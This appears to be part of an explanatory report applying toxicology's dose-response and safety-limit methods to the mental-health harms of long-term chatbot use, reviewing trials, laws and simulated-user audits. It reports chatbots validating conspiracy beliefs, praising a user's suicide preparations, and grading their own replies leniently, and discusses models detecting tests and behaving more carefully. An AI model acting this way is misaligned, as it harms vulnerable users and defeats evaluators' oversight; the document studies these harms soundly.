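Before the trial began, the researchers also asked participants how much they already used AI for emotional support and company, so that they could relate this to loneliness as an observational study would. The observational and trial results could differ because existing users may have years of use behind them. But if existing users were far lonelier than a month of conversations could make them, a likely explanation would be selection, meaning that lonelier people are more likely to turn to AI in the first place.

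### Limiting use

Researchers can also randomly assign people different caps on their use. The two-week break from ChatGPT was a cap of zero, and caps of 10, 20 and 40 minutes a day would give several points on a dose-response curve. Here too, the cap must affect people only through their use of the chatbot. That condition fails if they open a competitor's app when their minutes run out, or if being cut off in the middle of a conversation about a divorce is upsetting in itself.

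The points on the curve would also describe different people, because a 10-minute cap changes the habits of many users, while a 40-minute cap changes only those of the heaviest users. This may be an advantage for a safety test, because the heaviest users are the ones people worry about.

### Randomising the same people again and again

A third design randomises each person repeatedly. At the start of every week, for instance, a computer could randomly assign each person to use the chatbot for 10 or 40 minutes a day. After four weeks there are 16 possible histories. Two heavy weeks followed by two light ones give the same total use as the reverse order, so researchers could compare the two groups to see whether recent use matters more than earlier use. They could also see whether a heavy week does more harm to someone who has already had three than to someone who has had fewer.

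With 1,600 participants, each history has only about 100 people. To use the data efficiently, researchers have to make assumptions about how the effects of different weeks combine, for example that an effect fades at a constant rate. Participants must also stick to their assigned minutes in most weeks. Those who feel worst may be the least willing to cut down when assigned fewer minutes, and they would then be choosing their own doses again.

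### When no one can randomise

Nobody will run a five-year randomised trial, so researchers will have to learn about very long use partly from people who chose it. This is difficult because loneliness can be both a cause and a result of use. Suppose heavy use in January makes Daniel lonelier in February, and this loneliness makes him use the chatbot more in March and leaves him depressed in April. If researchers ignore his loneliness in February, they will blame his use in March for depression that the loneliness caused. But if they compare him only with people who were equally lonely in February, they will miss part of the harm from his use in January.

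Marginal structural models deal with this by giving people different weights. At each point, researchers estimate how likely each person was to choose the dose they did, given their history so far, and weight them by

w = 1 / P(first dose | history) × 1 / P(second dose | history) × …

If 80 of 100 lonely people use the chatbot heavily and 20 use it lightly, each heavy user counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people and each light user as 1/0.2 = 5, so each group counts as 100 people. Weighting people who are not lonely in the same way makes heavy and light users equally lonely on average, so loneliness no longer explains a difference between them. Because the model weights people by their loneliness instead of holding it constant, the result still includes any harm that chatbot use causes by making people lonelier.

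The method can reverse a conclusion. In 2000, Miguel Hernán, Babette Brumback and James Robins applied it to men with HIV. Doctors tended to prescribe the drug zidovudine as the men's immune systems failed, and men on the drug died at 3.6 times the rate of the others. Adjusting for their health at the start of the study reduced this ratio to 2.3. The marginal structural model reduced it to 0.7, so the drug now appeared to protect them.

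Those doctors based their decisions largely on blood counts, which the researchers also had. For chatbots, the method would require a record of everything important that affects both how much people use them and how they feel later. A company could log use exactly and ask some users about their mood every week, but it would not know about a quarrel that Daniel never mentioned. The method also requires some of the loneliest people to be light users. If only one in 100 of them is, that person counts as 100 people, and the result may depend on how he felt that month. Finally, the model for the probabilities has to be roughly right, and researchers can check this only for the things they measured.

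## Dose–response curves and no-effect levels

If researchers find out how many people get worse at each level of use, a developer or regulator will then want a single number for how many minutes a day are safe. Toxicologists have two ways of getting such a number from a study, and the older one tends to make a product look safer when the study is smaller.

### Reading a NOAEL off a study

In this invented trial, researchers randomly assign people to talk to a companion chatbot for up to 120 minutes a day over four weeks. They count people as worse if their loneliness rises by more than a threshold set beforehand, which separates adverse changes from those that are merely measurable.

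| Minutes a day | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who get worse | 10% | 11% | 13% | 17% | 25% |

The no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL, is the highest tested dose at which a study finds no adverse effect. In practice, "finds no effect" usually means that the group did not differ significantly from the control group. To check a dose, researchers can divide the difference by its likely chance error:

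z = (p₁ − p₀) / √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of people who get worse in the dosed group and the control group, p is the average of the two, and n is the number of people in each group. A difference is usually considered significant if z is above 1.96.

A larger trial can give a lower NOAEL even when the chatbot is equally harmful. With 100 people per group, z is 2.79 at 120 minutes and 1.45 at 60, so the NOAEL is 60 minutes. With 1,000 people per group and the same percentages, z is 2.10 at 30 minutes and 0.73 at 10, so the NOAEL is 10 minutes.

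| People per group | NOAEL |
|---|---|
| 20 | 120 minutes, the highest dose tested |
| 100 | 60 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10 minutes |
| 10,000 | None, because even 10 minutes has a significant effect |

A company that wants a generous limit therefore has an incentive to run a small trial. Correcting for multiple comparisons can also set the limit too high. If the researchers with 1,000 people per group correct for having tested four doses, z has to exceed 2.50 for an effect to count as significant, and the NOAEL rises from 10 minutes to 30.

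The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) warns that a NOAEL is not a biological threshold and does not establish that lower doses are free of risk. If none of ten animals shows an effect, the true rate could still be as high as 31%, and with fifty animals it could be as high as 7%. In simulations and re-analyses of real studies, the rate of harm at the NOAEL averaged about 5 to 20% above that of the controls. The NOAEL also has to be one of the tested doses, so if the researchers with 100 people per group had tested 90 minutes instead of 60, they might well have reported a NOAEL of 90 minutes.

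### The benchmark dose

In 1984 the statistician Kenny Crump proposed turning the procedure around. Researchers first choose a small increase in harm and then estimate the dose that produces it, which is the benchmark dose. For outcomes that a person either has or doesn't have, they usually express the increase as extra risk:

extra risk = [P(d) − P(0)] / [1 − P(0)]

P(d) is the share of people who get worse at dose d, and P(0) is the share who get worse without exposure. The formula divides by 1 − P(0) because the chatbot can only add cases among people who would not otherwise have gotten worse. At 60 minutes a day, the extra risk is 0.07 / 0.90, or 7.8%.

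Suppose the researchers choose an extra risk of 5%. The share who get worse is then 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90, or 14.5%. That lies between the 13% at 30 minutes and the 17% at 60, and a straight line between those two points gives

30 + 30 × (14.5 − 13) / (17 − 13) = 41.25

The benchmark dose is therefore about 41 minutes a day, although nobody in the trial used the chatbot for 41 minutes.

Toxicologists normally fit a curve through all the points instead of drawing a line between two of them. One common curve is

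P(d) = 1 − (1 − g) × e^(−b₁d − b₂d²)

where g is the share who get worse anyway, and b₁ and b₂ determine how steeply the curve rises and how much it bends. The invented data give roughly g = 0.10, b₁ = 0.00112 and b₂ = 0.0000034, and again a benchmark dose of about 41 minutes.

The estimate is uncertain, so EPA recommends starting from its lower confidence limit, the BMDL. For this curve, the BMDL is about 22 minutes with 100 people per group and about 30 minutes with 1,000. This reverses the incentive on trial size. A small trial tends to produce a stricter limit, so a company that wants a looser one has a reason to recruit more people.

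Several curves may fit the same data about equally well but give different estimates of the effects at low doses. The European Food Safety Authority's scientific committee, which considers the benchmark dose more advanced than the NOAEL, recommends fitting a set of curves and averaging the results, with more weight on the curves that the data support better (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022, *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*). But if a study tested only high doses, the curves below those doses are mostly guesswork, and averaging them doesn't fix that.

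Someone also has to choose the 5%. EPA asks researchers always to report the dose for a 10% extra risk so that chemicals can be compared, and it uses 10% because many animal studies can't detect much less. In the invented trial, that dose would be 75 minutes. Neither percentage is a scientific finding about how much loneliness is acceptable, and both would be far too high for psychosis.

For outcomes measured on a scale, such as a loneliness score, EPA prefers to use a change that experts consider significant for health. If nobody knows what that is, it uses a shift of one standard deviation in the average. This would be much too coarse for chatbots. The sycophantic chatbot in the three-week trial lowered satisfaction with other people by only 0.2 standard deviations compared with the neutral one. But if loneliness scores follow a bell curve and the loneliest 10% count as badly affected,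 a shift of that size toward loneliness puts 14% of people beyond the same cut-off. That is an extra risk of 4.4%, close to the benchmark in the example.

### What happens below the lowest dose

We can infer little from the invented trial about someone who uses the chatbot for five minutes a day. There may be a threshold dose below which the chatbot has no effect, or the risk may rise in a straight line from zero, so that every minute of use adds a little (the "linear no-threshold" model).

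The choice between a straight line and a threshold matters a great deal when many people get a small dose. Suppose 100 million people use the chatbot for five minutes a day. If risk rises in a straight line from zero to the benchmark dose, their extra risk is about 0.6%, and roughly 550,000 of them get worse because of the chatbot. If there is a threshold at ten minutes, none of them do. The trial can't settle which is right, because with 1,000 people per group, the difference at ten minutes is 1 percentage point, give or take 2.7. It would need almost 15,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

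Toxicologists have therefore relied on what they know about how the harm occurs. Traditionally, they assumed a threshold for most effects and a straight line for cancer. EPA gives two reasons for the straight line: in theory a single mutation can start a tumour, and a chemical may add to a process already under way in the body.

The second reason could apply to loneliness. Some people are already close to giving up on their friends when they first open the app, and a little use may be enough to make them do so. Thresholds also differ between people. If one person tolerates five minutes and another three hours, the curve for the whole population rises gradually, even though each person has a sharp threshold. But it is hard to see how anyone could lose a friend by asking for a spreadsheet formula once a day. For companion use, it seems safer to assume that a large population has no common threshold,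 and to treat the straight line as an upper estimate of the risk at low doses.

Both models assume that harm never falls as exposure rises. In the four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI, however, attachment peaked at moderate warmth. Suppose 10% of people get worse with a neutral chatbot, 18% with a moderately warm one and 11% with a very warm one. A researcher who looks for the highest dose without a significant effect may pick the very warm chatbot. Anyone who treats that level of warmth as a safe upper limit will also approve the moderately warm chatbot, which does the most harm.

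A limit just below the peak would avoid this mistake, but it would also rule out the very warm chatbot, which does little harm. No single number can describe two safe ranges with a dangerous one between them. Standard benchmark-dose software may not reveal the problem, because every curve in the set that More and colleagues recommend only rises or only falls. Researchers who suspect a peak need to test several doses in the middle of the range and fit a curve that can both rise and fall.

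The same goes for time if chatbots resemble nutrients, because a maximum would then describe only one end of the safe range.

### From 41 minutes to 25 seconds

To set a limit for the public, toxicologists customarily divide the benchmark dose by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals in the study, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others.

There is some physiology behind the first factor. Small animals tend to get rid of chemicals faster, so a given dose per kilogram affects them less. Aurisano, Jolliet and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Points of Departure and Reference Doses*, adjusted animal doses for thousands of chemicals by dividing them by

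(human weight / animal weight)^0.25

A dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram in a 25-gram mouse corresponds to about 1.4 milligrams per kilogram in a 70-kilogram person, a factor of 7.3. A further factor applies when the study was short and people's exposure is long. Aurisano and colleagues divided by 2 to convert a subchronic dose to a chronic one, and by 5 to convert a subacute dose to a chronic one.

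Dividing 41 minutes by 100 leaves about 25 seconds a day. The trial lasted four weeks, which counts as subacute, so the result must be divided by another 5. That leaves about 5 seconds a day, which is too short to read a full answer.

One mistake is the factor for differences between species, which is unnecessary because the participants were people. Without it, the limit is about 4 minutes a day, or 50 seconds after the adjustment for the short trial. These limits are less absurd, but they would still rule out nearly every conversation that people find useful. Starting from the BMDL, as EPA recommends, would make all these numbers even smaller.

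The customary safety factors suit substances that people don't benefit from. If the limit for a pesticide residue in apples is ten times stricter than it needs to be, the person who eats the apple loses nothing. But too strict a limit on a beneficial substance, such as selenium, could deprive people of it. American experts set selenium's upper limit by dividing a NOAEL of 800 micrograms a day by only 2. Dividing by the customary 100 would have given 8 micrograms, far below the recommended intake of 55.

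Uncertainty factors also substitute for missing data. The factor of 10 for differences between people comes from experience with chemicals and is unlikely to be exactly right for chatbots. Lonely people, for example, might be twice as sensitive to a chatbot as other people, or fifty times as sensitive.

The best way to replace the customary factor of 10 is to study the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a trial recruits people who are already lonely and finds that they reach 5% extra risk at 15 minutes a day. The factor between them and the average participant is then 41/15, or 2.7, which can replace the 10. If they reach it at 2 minutes, the factor is about 20, and the customary 10 would not have protected them. Researchers could hardly assign people at high risk to two hours a day, but they could test short sessions and stop early, or ask vulnerable people who already use a chatbot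 heavily to cut down by different amounts. Similarly, if one group continued for a year, researchers could replace the factor of 5 with a measured one.

Multiplying one cautious factor by another gives a result that is more cautious than either. Suppose each of two factors is most likely around 3, with a 5% chance of being above 10. If they vary independently and follow the usual skewed (log-normal) distribution, their product has only a 5% chance of exceeding 49 and a 1% chance of exceeding 100. Aurisano and colleagues combine uncertainties in roughly this way to find the dose at which, with 95% confidence, no more than 1% of people would be affected. For chatbots, the studies needed to estimate even the most likely value of each factor don't exist yet. This method therefore can't currently produce a limit either, but people using it would have to state their assumptions.

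### Harms too rare for a trial

The methods described so far work for harms that affect several people in every hundred. Psychotic episodes and suicides are much rarer, and a trial may well include none.

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among 2,000 people is (1 − p)^2000. This is 5% when p is 0.15%, so even a trial of that size that finds no cases can't rule out a rate of about one in 670.

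Even with a control group, a trial must be very large to detect a rare harm. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a breakdown in an ordinary month, and a chatbot doubles that rate. A one-month trial would need about 23,500 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Drug companies have the same problem, which is why regulators continue to collect reports of side effects after a drug is on sale. Chatbot companies could monitor their products too, and they have an advantage over drug companies because they can often see the exposure itself in the transcripts.

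#### What 1.5 million conversations show

The largest published attempt is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could undermine a person's judgement: distorting beliefs about reality, replacing the person's values, or taking over decisions that depend on those values. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

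About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) could severely distort a user's view of reality. In typical severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were conspiring against them or that they had a divine mission. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 2,100 conversations could severely distort a user's values, and about 1 in 6,000 their actions. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

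These figures measure the potential for harm. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045 to 0.052%) and had taken distorted actions in 0.018% (0.016 to 0.021%). They consider both percentages likely lower bounds, since someone who ends a marriage on a chatbot's advice may never mention it in a later conversation.

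A trial of 2,000 people could not have measured anything this rare. But the narrow intervals account only for chance, not for the rating model's mistakes. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because rating a moderate case as severe still counts as agreement. Conversations with a moderate potential to distort reality were about five times as common as severe ones. If the model had wrongly rated one in 20 moderate conversations as severe, these errors would make up about a quarter of the "severe" cases.

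A rate per conversation is also not a rate per person. Someone who has one conversation a day has 365 a year. If the severe cases fell on users at random, about 24% of such people would have at least one within a year:

1 − (1 − 0.00076)^365 = 0.24

The true figure is probably much lower, because the same few people are likely to account for many of the cases. The researchers couldn't tell how much lower, because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. For the same reason, the analysis doesn't measure dose, so it can't show whether the hundredth conversation is riskier than the first.

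Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests studying users instead of messages, along with interviews and randomised trials. User-level monitoring could show how many people have a first severe conversation after 10, 100 or 1,000 hours of use. It would have all the problems that arise when people choose their own dose, but a sharp rise after a new model came out would still be a useful warning.

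Monitoring requires a stable sample. Sharma and colleagues found that worrying conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but only among conversations that users had chosen to rate. The increase may reflect a change in the models, in the users, or in which users choose to leave ratings. User satisfaction can't replace monitoring either, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but users who appeared to have acted on false beliefs remained satisfied.

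### Three hours in the law

Lawmakers have begun to set numerical rules for chatbot use. The rules below set times for a reminder, but none sets a maximum amount of use.

| Rule | Who gets the reminder | When | What it tells them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours of continuing use | To take a break, and that the chatbot is not human |
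| New York, companion law | All users | At the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours of continuing use | That they are not communicating with a human |
| China, draft rules | All users | After more than two hours of consecutive use | To take a break |

California's rule is in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), which the governor approved that October. New York's is in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025). Both rules are in force. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

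China's position is less clear. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes the two-hour prompt, and Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* presents it as a guard against over-immersion. The final rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, forbid providers to induce emotional dependency or addiction, or to undermine users' real relationships, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). That summary mentions no time limit, so it is unclear whether the two-hour prompt survived from the draft. Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* reports that the final rules also exempt some tools for work, education and research. They would therefore probably cover the chatbot Daniel talks to about his divorce, but perhaps not the one Ruth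 uses for her spreadsheets.

In toxicology's terms, all three reminders depend on session length and ignore frequency, duration and intensity. Daniel talks to his chatbot for an hour every night. After a year he has spent 365 hours with it but has never reached the two or three hours in one session that trigger a repeat reminder. In the invented trial, using the chatbot for two hours a day makes an additional 15 people in every hundred worse, and even they would never get California's reminder.

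None of these rules appears to rest on dose–response data. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, defended the reminder in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* by saying that it interrupts the process of becoming attached. This theory of what a reminder does gives no reason to choose three hours over one. The number is unlikely to rest on better data, because the main trials so far have not assigned people to different numbers of hours. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts 16 states that passed chatbot laws this year. It finds little evidence that design features cause emotional harm across the population.

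The commission nevertheless recommends legislation, arguing that some users have suffered extreme harm and that lawmakers who waited for conclusive science on social media acted too late. This is a reasonable argument for reminders, since dismissing an unnecessary one takes the user only a few seconds. A hard cap would need much better evidence, because it could cut off someone in distress.

The laws could also help produce that evidence, but they hardly do so yet. From July 2027, California's operators must report how often they referred users to crisis services and what their protocols are, but not how long those users' conversations lasted or how many months they had used the chatbot. According to Latham & Watkins, China requires a safety assessment when a service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. This at least ties scrutiny to the number of people exposed,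 which matters for rare harms.

A regulator could learn more by letting operators randomise the reminder, so that some users see it after 30 minutes, some after an hour and some after three. If the earlier reminders shortened people's use, researchers could compare how the groups felt some months later. The comparison would show whether the reminders do any good and could supply some of the first points on a real dose–response curve.

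## Simulated users as a first screen

A trial or a test of reminders can only begin once people are using the chatbot. Toxicologists usually get an earlier warning because they test a chemical on cells and animals before anyone decides whether to expose people to it. Chatbot developers can do something similar by having a second language model play the user. They can then simulate a month of conversations in less than a month, without hurting anyone. Researchers can also simulate people whom no ethics committee would let them put at risk, such as children or people close to a psychotic episode.

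A screen can be useful without being very accurate. Suppose 10 of 100 chatbot versions would harm people, and the screen flags 8 of them along with 18 of the 90 harmless ones. If the developer drops every flagged version, 74 remain, of which 2 are harmful. The harmful share has fallen from 10% to under 3% before anyone has used the product.

These rates are invented, though. To find the real ones, researchers would need chatbots with known long-term effects on people, and there are hardly any. Toxicologists have had decades to learn where animal tests fail to predict effects on people. Chocolate, for example, can kill a dog at a dose that is harmless to a person.

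### How the test works

Suppose a developer wants to know how a chatbot would treat someone like Martin, who kept asking whether he could turn down dinner.

1. The researchers write a persona. Martin's might say that he is new in town, shy, and relieved whenever a plan falls through.
2. A language model plays Martin and writes his messages, and the chatbot under test answers them.
3. After each simulated day, a program summarises the conversation and passes the summary on to the next day, so that Martin can mention last week's invitation and the chatbot can remember it.
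4. A judge scores the chatbot's replies, as in shorter tests.
5. The researchers compare the scores across turns, days or stages of an illness to see whether the replies get worse.

How well a judge detects slow harms depends heavily on how much of the history it sees. For example, only a judge with the whole history could notice that the chatbot never asked about the people who kept inviting Martin.

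### Replies that feed a vulnerability

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a test for chatbot replies that would be fine for most people but reinforce a particular user's problem. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may ask whether a door handle could have made them ill. Reassurance brings relief, which makes them more likely to ask again, so the checking continues. The study later appeared in *Nature Medicine* as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*.

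The researchers created 30 personas by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement, permission to do something risky, or a closer bond with the chatbot. Each persona had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots. A judge scored the 810 conversations from 1 to 10 on 13 aspects of mental-health safety.

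The chatbots gave concerning replies to nearly every persona. These replies became more common as conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. Newer models were safer than older ones, apart from Grok. Scores were least concerning when users wanted reassurance or a way to avoid something, roughly as Martin did. Chatbots may handle such requests well, or ten turns may be too few for the harm to show.

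For the published version, the researchers added an experiment that no human trial could run. In about 500 conversations, they replaced the first reply that scored 7 or worse with a safer one, then had the same simulated user continue from both the original and the safer version. After the safer version, the chatbot's next reply was 0.68 points less concerning than after the original, and its fifth was still 0.42 points less concerning.

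This is good evidence that one reply can affect the rest of a conversation. But an "interaction loop" also requires the user to change, and the evidence for that is much weaker. The simulated users pushed slightly less hard after a safer reply, though they had instructions to keep pushing whatever happened. The researchers accept that a conclusive answer would need more realistic simulated users.

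Twenty-seven doctors also rated a sample of the exchanges. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's, higher than the 0.41 between two doctors who rated the same reply. With that much disagreement among doctors, even a judge that always gave the average opinion of many doctors would have a correlation of only about √0.41, or 0.64, with a single doctor, so 0.49 is respectable. In a separate check, models rated their own replies 0.9 points less concerning than other models did, which is a good reason not to let a chatbot grade its own replies.

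The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns that the results do not estimate how often such conversations occur in ordinary use, because the test deliberately puts chatbots under pressure. Like a high-dose animal study in toxicology, SIM-VAIL tests for hazard.

### Thirty simulated days

In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models as companions for simulated users. Their framework, TSJ (Theater-Stage-Judge), covers four developmental stages, from early childhood to the late twenties, with six different risks for each stage, or 24 in all. Testing every model on each risk at three levels of vulnerability gave 432 simulated relationships, each lasting 30 days with up to seven turns a day.

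TSJ represents a simulated user's mind as a set of numbers between 0 and 1 for traits such as separation anxiety. At the end of each day, a language model called the director reads the conversation and moves each number up or down by at most 0.2. Another model turns the numbers into an inner monologue, and a third uses the monologue to write the next day's messages. The judge scores each day's replies from 0 (dangerous) to 4 (excellent). If a day goes badly, the judge looks for the earlier reply that started the trouble and takes a point off that day's score.

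On average, the models scored lowest on supporting young adults' independence (1.92) and helping them connect with other people (2.06), and did better at following explicit safety rules. Two of them, GPT-4o and Qwen3, did worse with moderately vulnerable users than with highly vulnerable ones, perhaps because only obvious distress triggers safeguards. The judge agreed well with three human experts on a sample of 100 episodes, so these results are a reasonable guide to what developers should look at.

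#### Does safety decline over the month?

Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate long-term safety. They base this on the share of relationships in which the average score so far is at least as high as the day 1 score. By day 30, this share had fallen to 47%, averaged over the six models.

However, the share has to start at 100%, because on day 1 the average so far is the day-1 score. It can then fall to about half by chance alone. Imagine a chatbot that never changes. It scores 4 on a random 60% of days and 2 on the rest. A relationship that starts with a 4 falls below its starting level at the first 2, while one that starts with a 2 can never fall below it. The share that remains on day t is

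0.4 + 0.6^t

| Day | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share at or above the day-1 score | 100% | 76% | 48% | 41% | 40% |

The chatbot is exactly as safe on day 30 as on day 1, but this looks like a steep decline in safety. The same effect may explain why GPT-5 had the highest average safety score but the second-lowest share on day 30 (43%), since a model that starts near the top of the scale has little room to rise. It also casts doubt on the finding that a test needs about 20 days, or 140 turns, to give a stable result, because a running average always settles as more days are added.

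Safety may still have declined. A better test would be to plot each day's average score before the judge's later deductions, because that line would stay flat if nothing changed.

### Scenarios built from real cases

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases that linked chatbots to addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide. A language model adapted each case to 24 combinations of age, gender and income, with five versions of each, for 2,160 scenarios in total. In every scenario the user gets steadily worse, in stages taken from clinical research. Four models produced 157,054 turns of conversation.

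The judge rated 53% of replies after the opening messages as making further harm less likely and 37% as making it more likely. On average, 87% of GPT-5's replies made further harm less likely, compared with 26% for Euryale, a model popular for role-play.

Most models did worse at the first signs of trouble than in an open crisis. GPT-5's share of helpful replies rose from 76% in the first stage to 93% in the fourth. In one scenario, a user who is preparing for suicide mentions putting the household bills on automatic payment and writing down passwords for a niece. Google's Gemma called this practical and brave.

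Some of this pattern may come from the judge, which was given a description of each scenario, including its expected ending, but not the earlier conversation. Knowing the ending can make an ordinary early reply look like a missed warning.

The researchers also wrote all the user's messages in advance. This makes the comparison between models fair, because each one receives the same messages. But the user then deteriorates even if every reply is excellent, so the study can show how a chatbot treats someone who is getting worse, but not whether the chatbot makes them worse.

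*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested the Replika app itself. Its nine personas first chatted with the app about their lives, because a companion app may treat a new account differently from an old one. In 1,674 exchanges, many on subjects chosen to be risky, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful.

| | Longest history | Does the user react to replies? | What the judge sees |
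|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 10 turns | Yes | The whole conversation, and each exchange alone |
| Shen and colleagues | 30 days, up to 210 turns | Yes | Each day, then earlier days if something goes wrong |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Up to five stages of illness | No | Each exchange alone, with a description of the case |

### What the tests measure and what they assume

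These tests simulate the user but run a real chatbot, so researchers can compare what it writes after 200 turns with what it wrote after two, and inspect what the system has stored. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that routine conversations alone can shift a personalised agent's saved memory in risky directions. This finding doesn't depend on a theory of human psychology, because researchers can read the memory before and after the conversations.

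Tests with simulated users leave out the person, who is also changed by past conversations. A rat that eats enough cadmium gets kidney damage, but a simulated user doesn't become lonely. At most, a number labelled "loneliness" goes up according to a rule the designers chose.

Suppose two teams each simulate a user who has one warm conversation a day with a chatbot. The user's dependence on the chatbot starts at 0 and can rise to 1, and both teams assume that each conversation adds 0.05. The first team assumes that dependence doesn't fade, so it reaches the maximum on day 20. The second assumes that half of it fades by the next day, so it never exceeds 0.1. Even if the chatbot wrote the same replies in both simulations, the first team would report severe dependence and the second almost none. Neither could show that the other was wrong, because nobody knows the half-life of dependence in real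 people.

TSJ's rule is less crude, because the director bases each change on the day's conversation. But the director is a language model predicting how a child would react, and the limit of 0.2 a day still allows a trait to cross the whole scale in five days.

The rule can also affect the chatbot's scores. If it makes the simulated user needier each day, the chatbot's replies may get worse just because the messages are needier. Researchers could check this by rerunning the simulation with a user whose state of mind stays the same. If the replies still get worse, the cause is probably in the system, such as its memory or the growing length of the conversation.

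### How realistic are simulated users?

The doctors who rated SIM-VAIL's exchanges found 80% of the simulated user's messages at least broadly plausible. But they knew a language model had written the messages and saw only one user message at a time. A simulated user could still be implausible over forty messages, even if each message is plausible on its own.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people who worked through tasks with an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative, too alike and rarely frustrated in a realistic way, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however, concludes that simulators with detailed user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating AI assistants.

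Both results could be right for the tasks studied. But completing a task is closer to Ruth's spreadsheet work than to Daniel's evenings, and neither result shows whether a simulator can predict how Daniel will feel after a month. Too much cooperation would be a particular problem over that period, because a simulated user programmed to come back every evening can't get bored and stop.

### Predicting a trial in advance

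Researchers can best test whether simulated users change as people do by using them to predict the results of a human trial. Before the five-group study began, for example, researchers could run all five groups with simulated users and publish a forecast for each difference between groups. They would then run the trial and compare its results with the forecasts.

The forecast should include outcomes that may not change. For the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a simulator designed so that effects accumulate might well have predicted the rise in separation distress but missed the shrinking appeal of warmth and the lack of a detectable effect on emotional health. The forecast should also be more accurate than simple guesses, such as no change at all or a first-day effect that stays the same.

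Past trials are less suitable for this, because the model that plays the users may have seen the published results in its training data. New trials avoid this problem if the forecast comes first.

It is unclear whether anyone has published such a forecast for a trial of long-term chatbot use. The SIM-VAIL and TSJ studies compared their judges with human experts, which doesn't test whether the simulated users change realistically. In 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* still described direct comparisons between the behaviour of simulated and human users as scarce. More recently, *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites PRISM-X, a set of experiments on personalised models with both human and simulated users. Studies like these could test a forecast if researchers ran and published the simulated part first.

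Simulations are most valuable for people whom researchers can't ethically put in a trial, such as young children, but forecasts about these people are also the hardest to check. If a simulator had correctly predicted the results of several trials with adults, its forecasts for these groups would deserve some trust, but less than its forecasts for adults.

### When a chatbot recognises the test

A language model may answer more carefully if it detects signs of a test, whereas a rat's liver doesn't work any better because the rat is in a study. The model may also take the simulated user for a character in a story and play along, which would make it look worse than it is.

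Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which the chatbot recognised the audit. This is only mildly reassuring, because a chatbot can recognise a test without mentioning it. The nine models also all date from 2025 or earlier, and more capable ones may be better at spotting a simulation. A month-long simulation gives them more clues, such as a user who gets slightly worse every day and never has an ordinary week.

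Developers could check whether a model recognizes simulated users by mixing simulated conversations with real ones that users have agreed to share, and asking the model to tell them apart. If it does no better than guessing, recognition is unlikely to explain its scores. If it can usually tell, developers need better simulated users before relying on a passing result.

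## Where toxicology's assumptions do not hold

Unlike a chemical, a chatbot can recognise a test. Toxicologists' methods also rely on several other assumptions that fail for chatbots, and some of these failures are easier to fix than others.

### A test substance that stays the same

In a 90-day study, rats get the same chemical throughout, and the results apply to anyone later exposed to it. A chatbot may treat two people differently on the same day. As Li and colleagues point out, memory settings and a company's standing instructions can change how a fixed model behaves from one session to the next. Company updates also change the model itself for all users.

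Toxicologists have some experience with products that vary between users. Cigarette smoke is a mixture of thousands of chemicals, and a smoker's intake depends on how they puff. People who switched to "light" cigarettes often inhaled more deeply, so laboratory smoking machines underestimated their dose. Researchers can still study such a mixture as a whole. Similarly, a trial can assign people to a particular chatbot with its memory switched on and treat its adaptation to each user as part of the product.

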